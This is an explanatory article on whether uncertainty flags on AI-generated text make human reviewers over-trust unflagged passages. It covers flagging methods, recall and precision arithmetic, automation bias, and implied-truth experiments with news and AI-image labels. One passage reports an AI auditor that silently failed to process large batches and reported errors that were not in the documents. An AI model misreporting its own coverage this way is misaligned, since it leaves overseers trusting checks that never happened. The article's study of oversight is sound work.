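# Do uncertainty flags make reviewers trust unflagged AI output too much?

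## What is an uncertainty flag, and what is the worry about it?

An uncertainty flag is a mark on part of an AI system's output that warns the reader it may be wrong. It can be a red background behind a phrase, an underline, or a percentage next to a sentence. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, write false statements as fluently as true ones, so a flag is meant to show a reviewer where to look.

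Suppose a paralegal asks such a model for a one-page account of a client's case. The page comes back with three phrases in red: a judge's surname, a percentage and the date of a letter. The paralegal looks up all three, corrects the surname and passes the page on, but misses a serious mistake in the unmarked text, which says the client has 60 days to appeal when the real limit is 30. The flagging software missed it too, as any such software sometimes will. The paralegal might have looked up the deadline if nothing on the page had been red, because unmarked text can look as if somebody has already checked it when it appears next to marked text.

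People who build these tools share the concern. Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, a collection of test cases for error-marking software, warn that unsupported content the software misses may "pass as reliable". Microsoft's *Uncertainty highlighting*, a design example for software teams, recommends colouring words to which a model assigned low probability, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with a product's users.

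### How software decides what to flag

The flagger is whatever selects the parts to mark. It may be the model that wrote the text, another program or a person. Software flaggers mostly rely on a few signals.

An uncertainty flag can be based on the probability of each word. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for every candidate. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, used these probabilities to flag words in an experiment on medical questions. They averaged the log probabilities of each word's tokens, converted the average back into a probability, and subtracted it from one. A word with probability 0.2 therefore scores 0.8, and higher scores get a darker red. The weakness of this method is that a word may be improbable only because the phrasing is unusual. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026),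 in *SpanUQ*, illustrate this with a sentence that calls Marie Curie "a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901". The year is wrong (it was 1903), but "physicist" also gets a middling score because other continuations were likely too.

Many commercial models do not expose these probabilities, as *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) points out, so developers often have to work from the text alone. They can ask the model how sure it is. This stated confidence is easy to get but tends to be too high. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in models tuned on human feedback it can still be better calibrated than the raw probabilities, meaning closer to how often the model is right. Prompting alone does not reliably remove the overconfidence.

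Another way is to ask the same question many times and see whether the answers conflict. Zhang and colleagues generate 20 extra answers, and a second model compares each claim in the original answer with all of them. The claim's score is

contradictions ÷ (contradictions + confirmations),

and answers that do not mention the matter drop out. If twelve of the extra answers give 1903, four give 1901 and four give no year, the claim "1901" scores 12/16, or 0.75. The repeated answers make this ten to twenty times as expensive as reading a signal off a single one. It also fails completely when the model makes the same mistake every time. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of these methods, give the example of a mathematics question on which a small model's repeated answers agree on a wrong result. A method based on disagreement has nothing to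 flag there. The model's hidden state, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, did carry signs of uncertainty, and that is the reason for training "probes": small classifiers that read the hidden state directly. Probes need access to the inside of the model.

Lastly, a second model can check the claims against source documents or the web. This does not depend on the first model's uncertainty, so it can catch an error that the first model repeats with full confidence. But it is slow. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) note that a single sentence may contain tens of claims, each needing several searches.

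### Flagged or unflagged, right or wrong

With any method, every statement falls into one of four groups. Zhang and colleagues provide real numbers for all four. They gave 2,000 passages from a model's answers, each containing one claim, to five annotators from outside the team, who had to find an external reference for every verdict. If a disagreement score of 0.5 or more counts as a flag, the passages divide as follows (the counts are calculated from the percentages they report).

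| | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 226 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 147 | 1,562 |

*Recall* is the share of all errors that the flagger flags, which here is 226 of 373, or about 61%. *Precision* is the share of flags that mark real errors, which here is 226 of 291, or about 78%. The 147 in the lower left are *unflagged errors*, like the paralegal's deadline. Zhang and colleagues call these 147 "confident hallucinations" because the model had repeatedly produced the same false claim.

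A designer can trade precision against recall by moving the threshold. On the same data, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 would raise recall to about 76% and lower precision to about 64%. The reviewer would have 438 flags to check instead of 291, and about 91 errors would still be unflagged.

Recall also depends heavily on the method and on the kind of text. Obeso and colleagues measured how many invented names, dates and citations different flaggers catch if each may wrongly flag one in ten of the genuine ones. These are their results for Llama-3.3-70B, a freely downloadable model from 2024:

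| Signal | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of word probabilities | 30% | 24% | 55% |
| Disagreement between repeated answers | 39% | 26% | 55% |
| Probe on the hidden state | 65% | 65% | 86% |
| Probe plus light retraining of the model | 72% | 71% | 95% |

Every method does worse on long answers, which are the ones a reviewer most needs help with. Even with a false-alarm rate of one in ten, more than half of the flags can be false alarms. If a page held ten invented names and ninety real ones, the best flagger here would mark about seven of the invented names and nine of the real ones.

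Checking with a second model works better on some texts. In SHAM-Bench, GPT-5-mini marked at least part of 74.9% of the 10,066 passages that human annotators had labelled as unsupported. Another model sorted the passages it missed and attributed 64% of them to annotator mistakes. Nobody checked that sorting by hand, but if it is right, GPT-5-mini could have caught closer to 90% of the genuine errors. Most of the genuine errors it missed were subtle, such as a statement slightly more general than its source supports. Newer models may well miss fewer.

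Some errors give a flagger little or nothing to mark. The probes of Obeso and colleagues look for invented things, so they can miss a sentence that links a real judge to a real case the judge never heard. Missing content is even harder to flag. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI in legal work, observes that nothing in a draft points to the controlling precedent it left out, and that the only way to find the gap is to redo the research. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested five kinds of remedy for AI models that miss omissions when checking clinical notes, and none made their detection usable.

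### What plain text means

Most flagging displays use *one-sided marking*, which marks only the doubtful parts. *Two-sided marking* also marks the parts that the flagger has checked or judged reliable. One sample of legal text in the paper by Obeso and colleagues uses both. Its underlines are two-sided, with green for details that a web-searching model could confirm and red for those it could not. Its yellow shading is one-sided because it shows the probe's scores only from 0.4 upwards, so the reader cannot tell whether an unshaded word scored 0.02 or 0.39. In other one-sided displays, the flagger may have had no way to assess an unmarked passage.

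Readers who treat unflagged text as already checked show a form of *automation bias*. Mosier and colleagues, whose definition *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes in a discussion of hiring software, describe this bias as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads people to follow wrong recommendations (commission errors) and to overlook problems the system did not point out (*omission errors*). This section is concerned with omission errors, meaning the reviewer's lapses rather than content missing from the draft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of AI risks written for policymakers, says that both kinds of error are established in aviation and monitoring work with older automation. It also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checking AI suggestions corrected fewer of the wrong ones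 when a correction took extra effort. Correcting an unflagged error always takes extra effort, because the reviewer has to find it first.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who say that flags create false security may have any of three things in mind.

- **Belief.** Readers think an unflagged statement more likely to be true than they would if the page had no flags. Psychologists have tested this with warning labels on news stories, under the name "implied truth effect". Some extra belief is reasonable, since the flagger has picked out part of the errors. Only what goes beyond that is excess trust, and the amount can be calculated.
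- **Detection.** Reviewers find fewer of the errors in the unflagged part.
- **Outcome.** The work that finally leaves the reviewer's desk is worse than it would have been without flags.

How much a reviewer trusts unflagged text doesn't always match how well they catch its errors. One reviewer may trust the text and still look up every figure in it because office rules require it. Another may have no opinion about the text but miss its errors because they spent the afternoon on the flagged phrases.

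Even if both claims are true, flags may still improve the finished work, because they also help reviewers find the errors that are flagged. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both effects by having 120 medical students use prescribing software for invented patients, with one dangerous prescription in each case. The students missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of cases without alerts, in 8.3% when an alert marked it, and in 77.8% when the software marked a safe drug instead. That last condition always combined a missing alert with a false one, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. If a hospital's software marked the dangerous drug in more than roughly 41% of cases and marked a safe drug instead in the rest, these figures imply that the students would miss fewer dangerous drugs with the software than without it.

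That calculation is rough, and it leaves out two things that affect the outcome. First, false alarms also cause harm. The students withheld the safe drug in 64.3% of the cases where an alert had wrongly marked it. Second, some errors matter more than others. The paralegal corrected a surname but missed an error in a deadline, which is a bad trade even though the number of errors fell.

Measures of trust can also change when accuracy does not. In an experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, 192 people answered eight medical questions with the help of an AI that was wrong on half of them. Shading the uncertain words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Accuracy was 65.7% without shading and 64.8% with it, a difference well within what chance could produce. The experiment measured agreement with the whole answer, so it does not show that people trusted the unshaded words in particular.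 But measuring only agreement would have suggested a harm that the accuracy results do not show.

How much harm flags can do also depends on what reviewers would have found without them. If a reviewer would have missed an error anyway, a flag elsewhere on the page did not cause the miss. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the physicians in that study caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

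### Why the question matters for overseeing AI

Human oversight of AI often means that a person approves an output before anyone acts on it, but that person can rarely check everything. The answers that Zhang and colleagues studied contained 12 to 18 separate claims on average, though many were only a paragraph or two long, and AI systems now produce whole reports and programs. Flags are a good way to decide where to spend the reviewer's limited time. In the sample of 2,000 passages, a reviewer with time for only 15% of them would come across about 15% of the errors by choosing at random, but 61% by reading the flagged passages, which make up the same share of the text.

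By the same arithmetic, the flagger largely determines what a human looks at. A reviewer who spends all the available time on flagged passages will miss all 147 unflagged errors, however careful the checking is. When time is that short, the flags do little harm, since checking randomly chosen passages instead would have found only about 20 of those errors. The flags do more harm when the reviewer has time to read the rest but stops because it is unflagged.

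## How far should a reviewer trust what was not flagged?

A reviewer should trust unflagged text somewhat more than the same text on a page without flags. How much more depends mainly on how many of the errors the flagger catches. Take a report with 200 claims, 20 of them wrong, and a flagger with 60% recall and 80% precision. The flagger marks 12 of the errors and 3 correct claims, leaving 185 claims unflagged, 8 of them wrong. An unflagged claim therefore has a 4.3% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% for a claim picked at random from the whole report.

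### Calculating the risk

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer for any flagger. Let e be the share of all claims that are wrong, r the recall, and f the false-flag rate, meaning the share of correct claims that the flagger marks by mistake (here 3 of 180, or 1.7%). The chance that an unflagged claim is wrong is then

e(1 − r) ÷ [e(1 − r) + (1 − e)(1 − f)].

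The effect of a missing flag is easier to see in odds, the ratio of wrong claims to correct ones. The odds for the whole report are 20 to 180. Multiplying them by (1 − r) ÷ (1 − f), about 0.41 here, gives the odds for unflagged claims, 8 to 177.

That factor is below one whenever the flagger marks errors at a higher rate than correct claims (r > f). Any flagger that does better than chance meets this condition, so some rise in trust is rational. Pennycook and colleagues' model of warning labels on news, which the next section covers, uses the same inference.

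In the example, the risk in an unflagged claim is 4.3%. A reviewer who puts it at 1% is too trusting by 3.3 percentage points, and one who still assumes 10% is too suspicious.

To judge how far to trust unflagged claims, a reviewer needs to know the flagger's recall, which the page doesn't show. A page may have few flags because the draft is good or because the flagger misses errors. If the flagger in the example had a recall of 30% and the same three false flags, 7.3% of the unflagged claims would be wrong. With a recall of 90%, 1.1% would be wrong. Of Zhang and colleagues' 2,000 passages, 18.7% were wrong, compared with 8.6% of the unflagged ones.

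Even a low risk per claim adds up over a page. If errors occur independently, a page with 15 unflagged claims, each with a 4.3% risk of error, has a 48% chance of containing at least one mistake. If the risk were 10% per claim, that chance would be 79%.

### How well must reviewers still check the rest?

Recall also helps determine how far the checking of unflagged text can slip before flags do net harm. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, modelled a similar arrangement, in which software marks suspicious features on breast X-rays for a human reader. They split the reader's misses by whether the software had marked the cancer or not. The same split works for errors in a text:

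share of errors caught = r × (share of flagged errors caught) + (1 − r) × (share of unflagged errors caught).

Suppose reviewers catch 50% of errors when there are no flags, and 90% of flagged errors when there are. If the flags mark 60% of errors (60% recall), reviewers catch 54% of all errors (0.6 × 0.9) even if they never look at the unflagged text. At 30% recall, they catch only 27% of all errors through the flags. To get back to 50%, they must also catch about 33% of the unflagged errors (0.23 ÷ 0.70). Their detection rate for unflagged errors can therefore fall from 50% to about 33% before the flags do net harm.

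The break-even point depends heavily on how well reviewers do without flags. This table shows what share of the unflagged errors they must still catch to break even, if they catch 90% of the flagged ones.

| Errors caught without flags | Recall 30% | Recall 60% | Recall 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 76% | 65% | 50% |

The same display could help a hurried reviewer and hurt a careful one. A reviewer who would find only 30% of the errors without flags is very unlikely to do worse with them. But for a reviewer who would find 80% unaided, a flagger with 60% recall has no net benefit if their detection rate for unflagged errors drops from 80% to 65%.

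Strigini and colleagues also caution that a better flagger cannot reduce the share of errors missed below the share of flagged errors that reviewers miss, which is 10% here. They add that tests without flags cannot establish the catch rate for unflagged errors, because people may behave differently when the software is present and has missed an error.

### Graver errors and shared blind spots

The sum above treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose an unflagged error does three times as much harm as a flagged one, as an error in the paralegal's deadline might compared with one in a surname. With 60% recall, the flags raise detection by 40 points on 60% of the errors, a gain of 24 points. Every point lost on the other 40% counts triple, so a fall in detection there from 50% to 30% cancels the gain. A reviewer who looks only at the flags does much worse than they would without flags, although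 they came out ahead in the simple sum.

The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the flagger mostly marks errors reviewers would easily catch themselves. Suppose there are 20 errors, ten easy and ten hard, and reviewers on their own catch 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. If a flagger with 30% recall marks six of the easy ones, reviewers who check exactly as before will catch only 37% of the remaining 14, barely above the 33% they need. A low catch rate on unflagged errors therefore does not prove that flags made anyone careless, since the remaining errors may be harder. A fair test compares catch rates for the same unflagged errors with and without flags elsewhere on the page.

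Strigini and colleagues model this overlap as a covariance. The overall miss rate is higher if the software tends to fail on the cases where readers depend on it most. In the researchers' invented but realistic example, 90% of cancers are easy to see and 10% are difficult. Cutting the software's misses on the easy cancers tenfold lowers the readers' overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%, because readers find most of those anyway. The same improvement on the difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%.

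Some evidence suggests that people and AI flaggers notice different things. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) compared the comments of three AI review systems with the official human reviews of 70 scientific papers. The humans and the AI systems both commented on about 7 paragraphs per paper. The AI systems raised about 15 more points that the humans did not, and the humans raised 9 that no AI system did. But the humans' extra points were mostly about scope, novelty and motivation, so the comparison gives little evidence of whether people catch the factual errors that software misses.

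### When is a check worth its cost?

A reviewer also needs a rule for when to stop looking things up. Say that looking up a claim takes k minutes, that an error which gets through costs c minutes later on, and that repairing it now costs R minutes. If the claim has probability p of being wrong, and the lookup would expose the error, the lookup pays when

p > k ÷ (c − R).

If a lookup takes three minutes and a repair takes ten, a claim with a 10% chance of being wrong is worth checking when a missed error would lose more than 40 minutes of work. At 4.3%, the threshold is about 79 minutes. A reviewer can therefore sensibly stop looking up claims that a good flagger has passed if an error would lose between 40 and 79 minutes. Missing an appeal deadline does far more harm than losing 79 minutes, so the paralegal should look up every deadline, flagged or not.

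Doctors have long used similar reasoning. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two limits for ordering a diagnostic test. Below the lower limit, the disease is too unlikely for the test to be worthwhile, and above the upper limit, it is better to treat straight away. The upper limit also has a counterpart in reviewing, since deleting a flagged sentence may take less work than checking it if the sentence is very probably wrong and easy to do without.

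In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) reaches a rule of the same form for a reviewer who searches a whole draft, with k as the average time needed to find an error that is there. If finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10, and an error that escapes takes ten hours to deal with, checking is worthwhile as long as more than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Lijo also calculates that, on drafts bad enough that the reviewer still does some checking, underestimating the error rate tenfold saves about 12 minutes of work per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once somebody has dealt with the extra errors. Overestimating it tenfold loses only 7 minutes.

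Lijo tested part of this on AI reviewers. A Claude model checked 40 AI-drafted briefs, each with nine company figures, and 30% of the briefs contained a planted wrong figure. When Lijo told the model the true rate, it let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, out of a possible nine, and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. It corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it. Its instructions set penalties for lookups and errors that made a full check worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error, so skipping the full check was sensible given the false 3% rate. People who wrongly believe that unflagged text is almost free of errors might reason the same way, but the experiment did not test people.

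### How many errors do current flaggers find?

The flagger in the worked example is close to a real one. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on published AI research papers. They checked 316 of its flags by hand and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. To measure recall, they planted 90 mistakes in five papers written by team members, and the checker found 60.0% of them. Across 2,500 papers, it flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. If both rates held there, each paper would also contain two or three unflagged mistakes on average.

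More recent models do better. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the errors planted in 24 papers with only a simple prompt, and 71.6% inside a program built for reviewing. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and GPT-5.5 found 71. The commercial service Reviewer3 found 30 of those 100 errors and 26.5% of the errors in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*. Reviewer3 lists only a paper's most important problems, so a passage it does not mention may still contain smaller errors.

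These percentages depend on how hard the planted errors are. The models found Litvak's first set too easily, so Litvak replaced it with a subtler one, partly by deleting text. Nobody knows how closely such errors resemble the ones in real drafts. High recall can also come with many flags. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to find Litvak's 71 errors, and Litvak did not measure how many of the other comments were right.

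Recall also varies widely between kinds of error. The table includes the results for scientific papers and one from *LongNovel* (2026) for summaries of novels.

| Text | Model | Finds more often | Finds less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI papers | GPT-5 | Formulas, 67% | Cross-references, 54% |
| Papers from eight fields | GPT-5.5 | Experimental design, 85% | Small changes to equations, 47% |
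| Summaries of novels | GPT-5.2 | Numbers, 83% | Time and sequence, 36% |

Mathematical errors are the best category in one row and the worst in another, so a reviewer cannot assume that a flagger is reliable on maths. A good result on one kind of text also may not carry over to another. Huang and Lane tested a detector trained on a collection called RAGTruth. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, it scored 0.84 on summaries from that collection and 0.32 on summaries from a different one.

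How far a reviewer can trust unflagged text also depends on where it sits in the document and how much material the model was given. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), small models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B found between 13% and 42% of the errors in financial documents, and the models tested were worst at finding errors in the middle of a document. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro found 50% of the planted errors when it received one document at a time and 60% in small batches. In large batches it found only 2.8%, so the absence of a flag was almost no evidence that the text was correct. It gave no warning that it had not got through the material, and it reported errors that were in none of the documents.

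### Confident mistakes

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse flagging methods do on errors that a model repeats every time. They asked models each question 15 more times to separate these errors from those that varied. They scored each method by how often it rated a wrong answer as more doubtful than a correct one, so 0.5 is chance. On science questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, a method that looks for disagreement between repeated answers scored 0.88 on the errors that varied and 0.46 on the repeated ones. Because that score is below 0.5, the absence of a flag is, if anything, a slight sign of a repeated error. This happens because correct answers sometimes vary, while repeated errors by definition never do. A probe on the model's hidden state did better on repeated errors, but its score still fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

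Larger models made fewer errors that varied, but about as many that stayed the same. If that pattern continues, this method will be unable to flag a growing share of the errors in AI text. Such errors don't always come from gaps in knowledge. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents models giving false answers with high certainty to questions they can otherwise answer correctly, and finds that existing remedies help little.

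A second model helps more if it makes different mistakes from the first. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of the repeated errors of Qwen2.5-14B were also repeated errors of Llama 3.1 70B. Adding a probe on a second model raised the score from 0.79 to 0.87. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, and that more accurate models agreed more. This does not necessarily contradict Tan and colleagues, because the 60% figure leaves out every question that one of the two models got right, and those are the questions on which a second model is useful.

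*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows both effects in one test. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so some other model had the correct answer on about five in six of the best model's mistakes. A flagger that marked every disagreement would catch those mistakes, though it would also mark many correct answers. Pooling error-finders similarly raises recall. All the models in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* together found 83.3% of the planted errors, and all of Litvak's systems together found 93 of 100.

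### Missing content

The seven errors that none of Litvak's systems found were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, explain why omissions are so hard to find. They had models review lists of acceptable answers, some with a wrong item added and some with a correct item removed. The models noticed the additions six to seven times as often as the removals. To find a missing item, a reviewer has to produce the list again rather than just check the items already there.

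The same difficulty appears in clinical notes that AI writes from recorded consultations. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that the best of eight ordinary checking prompts flagged 8.3% of the notes with something missing and 6.5% of the complete ones. If 30% of all notes were incomplete, then by the formula above 29.6% of the unflagged notes would be too, so a reader would learn almost nothing from the absence of a flag.

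Detection improved when the software first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The best version flagged 36.9% of the incomplete notes and 6.2% of the complete ones, which would bring the 30% down to about 22%. A companion study, *One note in three* (2026), reports that this version caught 58.9% of the critical omissions, so the omissions it missed here were more often minor. The method needs a transcript to compare the note with, and many AI drafts have no comparable source.

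People do not seem to have the same weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that physicians reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors. They missed most of both, but looking for missing content is still one of the ways a human reviewer can add most to what a flagger finds.

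## Do warning labels on some items make people believe the unlabelled ones?

Warning labels on some news items do make people believe the unlabelled ones more, but usually only a little. In several experiments, belief rose by one or two points on a 100-point scale. One experiment that asked about sharing instead of belief found a rise of about six points for unlabelled false headlines. Other experiments found no measurable change. Researchers call the rise the *implied truth effect*, and it is the best-tested form of the worry that uncertainty flags make people trust unflagged output too much.

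The question first came up after the 2016 US presidential election, when Facebook began putting the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on stories that outside fact-checkers had found to be false. Inventing a story takes much less time than checking one, so most false stories were likely to stay untagged. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) pointed out that a reader can take a missing tag to mean either that nobody has checked the story yet or that somebody has checked it and found it to be true.

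### The original model and experiments

Pennycook and colleagues began with a mathematical model of a reader who uses Bayes' rule. The reader has a prior belief about whether a headline is true, and estimates how likely fact-checkers are to have checked it and how often they get it wrong. Whatever these numbers are, a warning lowers the reader's belief in the headline and a missing warning raises it. Suppose the reader thinks a headline has a 50% chance of being true, that fact-checkers check half of all headlines, and that they never make mistakes. Half of false headlines and all true ones then carry no warning, so a missing warning raises the chance that the headline is true from 50% to 67%.

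The model also predicts that the effect will disappear if fact-checkers label both the true and the false headlines they find, because an unlabelled headline is then one that nobody has checked.

For the first experiment, in July and August 2017, the researchers recruited 5,271 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person saw 24 headlines laid out as Facebook posts, 12 true and 12 fabricated. One group saw no tags, and the other saw the "Disputed" tag on six of the fabricated headlines. Everyone rated how accurate each headline was. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, which is multiplied by 100 here.

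False headlines scored 22.0 on average in the group without tags. In the group with tags, tagged false headlines scored 18.7 and untagged ones 22.9. True headlines scored 53.0 without tags and 54.2 in the group with tags. Across all untagged headlines, scores were 1.1 points higher in the group with tags (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 1.8), about a third of the size of the drop for tagged headlines. The tag was subtle, and Pennycook and colleagues suspect that many participants didn't notice it or didn't understand it.

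In the second experiment, in February 2019, the researchers made the warning much harder to miss by stamping the word FALSE in red across the picture. They recruited 1,568 social media users who said they would be willing to share political content, and asked them whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines. They told everyone that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines. One group saw no stamps, a second saw FALSE on 12 of the 16 false headlines, and a third also saw TRUE on 12 of the 16 true ones. This table shows the share of headlines that people said they would consider sharing.

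| Headline | No stamps | FALSE stamps only | FALSE and TRUE stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped FALSE | | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, no stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, no stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped TRUE | | | 46.0% |

When only FALSE stamps were used, willingness to share unstamped false headlines rose by 6.4 percentage points. The effect of having no stamp in that group was statistically indistinguishable from the effect of a TRUE stamp in the third group, where some true headlines carried one. In the third group, willingness to share unstamped headlines, both false and true, fell below its level in the group without stamps. The model had predicted no change for the false ones, so people seem to have treated a missing stamp as a mild warning.

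Participants' own explanations fit the model. In the group with only FALSE stamps, 38.3% thought that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, compared with 16.0% in the group with both stamps. The first figure probably overstates how mistaken people were. The researchers had told this group that an unstamped headline was either unchecked or found to be true, but the questionnaire listed only "unchecked" and "checked and verified", so participants had to write the correct answer in a box for other answers, which 6.3% did.

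### How much of the extra trust was a mistake?

People in these experiments had good reason to trust the unlabelled headlines more, although the implied truth effect is often described as an error. In the group with only FALSE stamps, 16 of the 20 unlabelled headlines were true, so an unlabelled headline had an 80% chance of being true, compared with 50% in the group without stamps. In the first experiment, the chance rose from 50% to 67%, while the average rating rose by only about one point. Accuracy ratings are not probabilities, and nobody told the participants in the first experiment how many headlines the fact-checkers had looked at. Still, these numbers give no evidence that people, on average, trusted the unlabelled headlines more than they should have.

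The implied truth effect was statistically clear, but the labels still did more good than harm overall. Averaged over all 16 false headlines, stamped and unstamped, willingness to share was 29.8% without stamps, 21.1% with only FALSE stamps and 17.0% with both kinds (calculated from the table). People who saw only FALSE stamps were also more willing to share true headlines than people who saw no stamps.

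Pennycook and colleagues warn that this could reverse on a real platform, where labels reach fewer false stories. They estimate that if fact-checkers tag fewer than a third of false headlines, the tags will increase the average belief in false headlines and their spread. The reasoning is simple. If a tag lowers belief in a false headline by w points and raises belief in each untagged one by i points, the two effects cancel when the share of false headlines with a tag is

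i ÷ (w + i).

For false headlines in the second experiment, i is 6.4 and w is 13.7, so the break-even share is 32%. In the first experiment, it is about 21%.

This estimate assumes that the rise in belief stays the same however few headlines carry a tag, but the researchers note that the rise may be smaller if people think most headlines go unchecked. There would be no break-even point if readers knew how many false headlines get tagged and reasoned correctly. Suppose half of all headlines are false, and fact-checkers tag 10% of the false ones and none of the true ones. Such a reader stops believing the tagged headlines completely and gives each untagged one a 52.6% chance of being true. Averaged over all false headlines, belief falls from 50% to 47.4%. Labels can increase the average belief in false items only if readers overestimate how many get labelled or reason badly in some other way.

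Facebook users could easily have made that mistake, because they had no way to know how many stories the fact-checkers reached. Pennycook and colleagues also cite a leaked company email from 2017, according to which Facebook took more than three days to tag a story after fact-checkers disputed it. During that time, the false story circulated untagged among tagged ones.

### Labels on AI-made images

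More recent experiments test labels that mark images as AI-made. China has required such labels since September 2025, and the European Union's AI Act also contains a labelling requirement. Unlike fact-checks, these labels describe how an image was made, which doesn't determine whether the claim it illustrates is true.

*Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, reports the experiment most like the headline studies. In April 2025, they showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI-made or altered images. Two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". A third group saw no labels. Participants said whether the event in each image had really happened.

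Both labels lowered belief in the labelled images by about 9 points out of 100, and the wording made no difference. Belief in the unlabelled images rose by 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.1), about a fifth as much. Pawelczyk and colleagues then split the unlabelled images by type. Belief in the real photographs rose by 2.4 points, which is a change in the right direction. Belief in the unlabelled AI images rose by 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. The experiment was too small to show whether these two increases really differed, so labels may mostly have helped people trust real photographs.

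*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes two larger experiments, with 11,044 participants in total, which also found that labelling only some AI-made media made the unlabelled content seem more authentic. It also reports that labels made people less willing to believe and share political news posts with AI-made images, even when the claims in the posts were true.

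In *It Works When It Works*, Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong report only limited evidence for the implied truth effect. Seeing labelled AI images barely changed how people judged later AI images without labels. The researchers think this is because the missing label made an image seem more authentic, but the earlier labels had also made people more suspicious of images in general, and the two reactions cancelled out. If they are right, people may respond to missing labels even when the measured effect is near zero, and the size of the effect could change with anything that makes readers more or less suspicious.

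The clearest evidence of misplaced trust comes from *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union judged whether the claims in news posts were true. The posts combined true and false claims with human-made and AI-made images in equal numbers. One group saw no labels, one saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI-made image, and one saw labels with some mistakes.

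Labels helped people reject false claims that came with AI-made images. But people who saw labels also believed more of the false claims with human-made images and fewer of the true claims with AI-made images. Belief in true claims with human-made images did not change measurably. Half of the claims with human-made images were false, so a missing label here did not indicate whether a claim was true. The extra belief in the false claims with human-made images was therefore clearly a mistake, unlike the extra trust in the headline studies.

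Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. On a scale where zero means pure guessing, the average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a difference only just large enough to be statistically significant. People relied on the labels in much the same way in the group where some labels were wrong. In that group, an unlabelled AI-made image could make a false claim more believable. Such an image corresponds directly to an unflagged error in an AI draft.

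Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for these results. People may have misread the label as a judgement about whether the claim was true, and taken its absence as a sign of truth. Or the labels may have drawn their attention to the dangers of AI, leaving less attention for older tricks such as a real photograph with a false caption. Only the first is an implied truth effect, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

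### Experiments that found no effect

The best-known contrary result comes from *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, by Clayton, Blair and colleagues, who ran an experiment with 2,994 people in May 2017. Most participants saw nine headlines, six of them false. In some groups, four of the six false headlines were tagged either "Disputed" or "Rated false". The tags clearly reduced belief in those four headlines. Belief in the two untagged false headlines rose by only 0.02 points on a four-point scale with "Disputed" tags and 0.04 points with "Rated false" tags, and neither rise was statistically significant.

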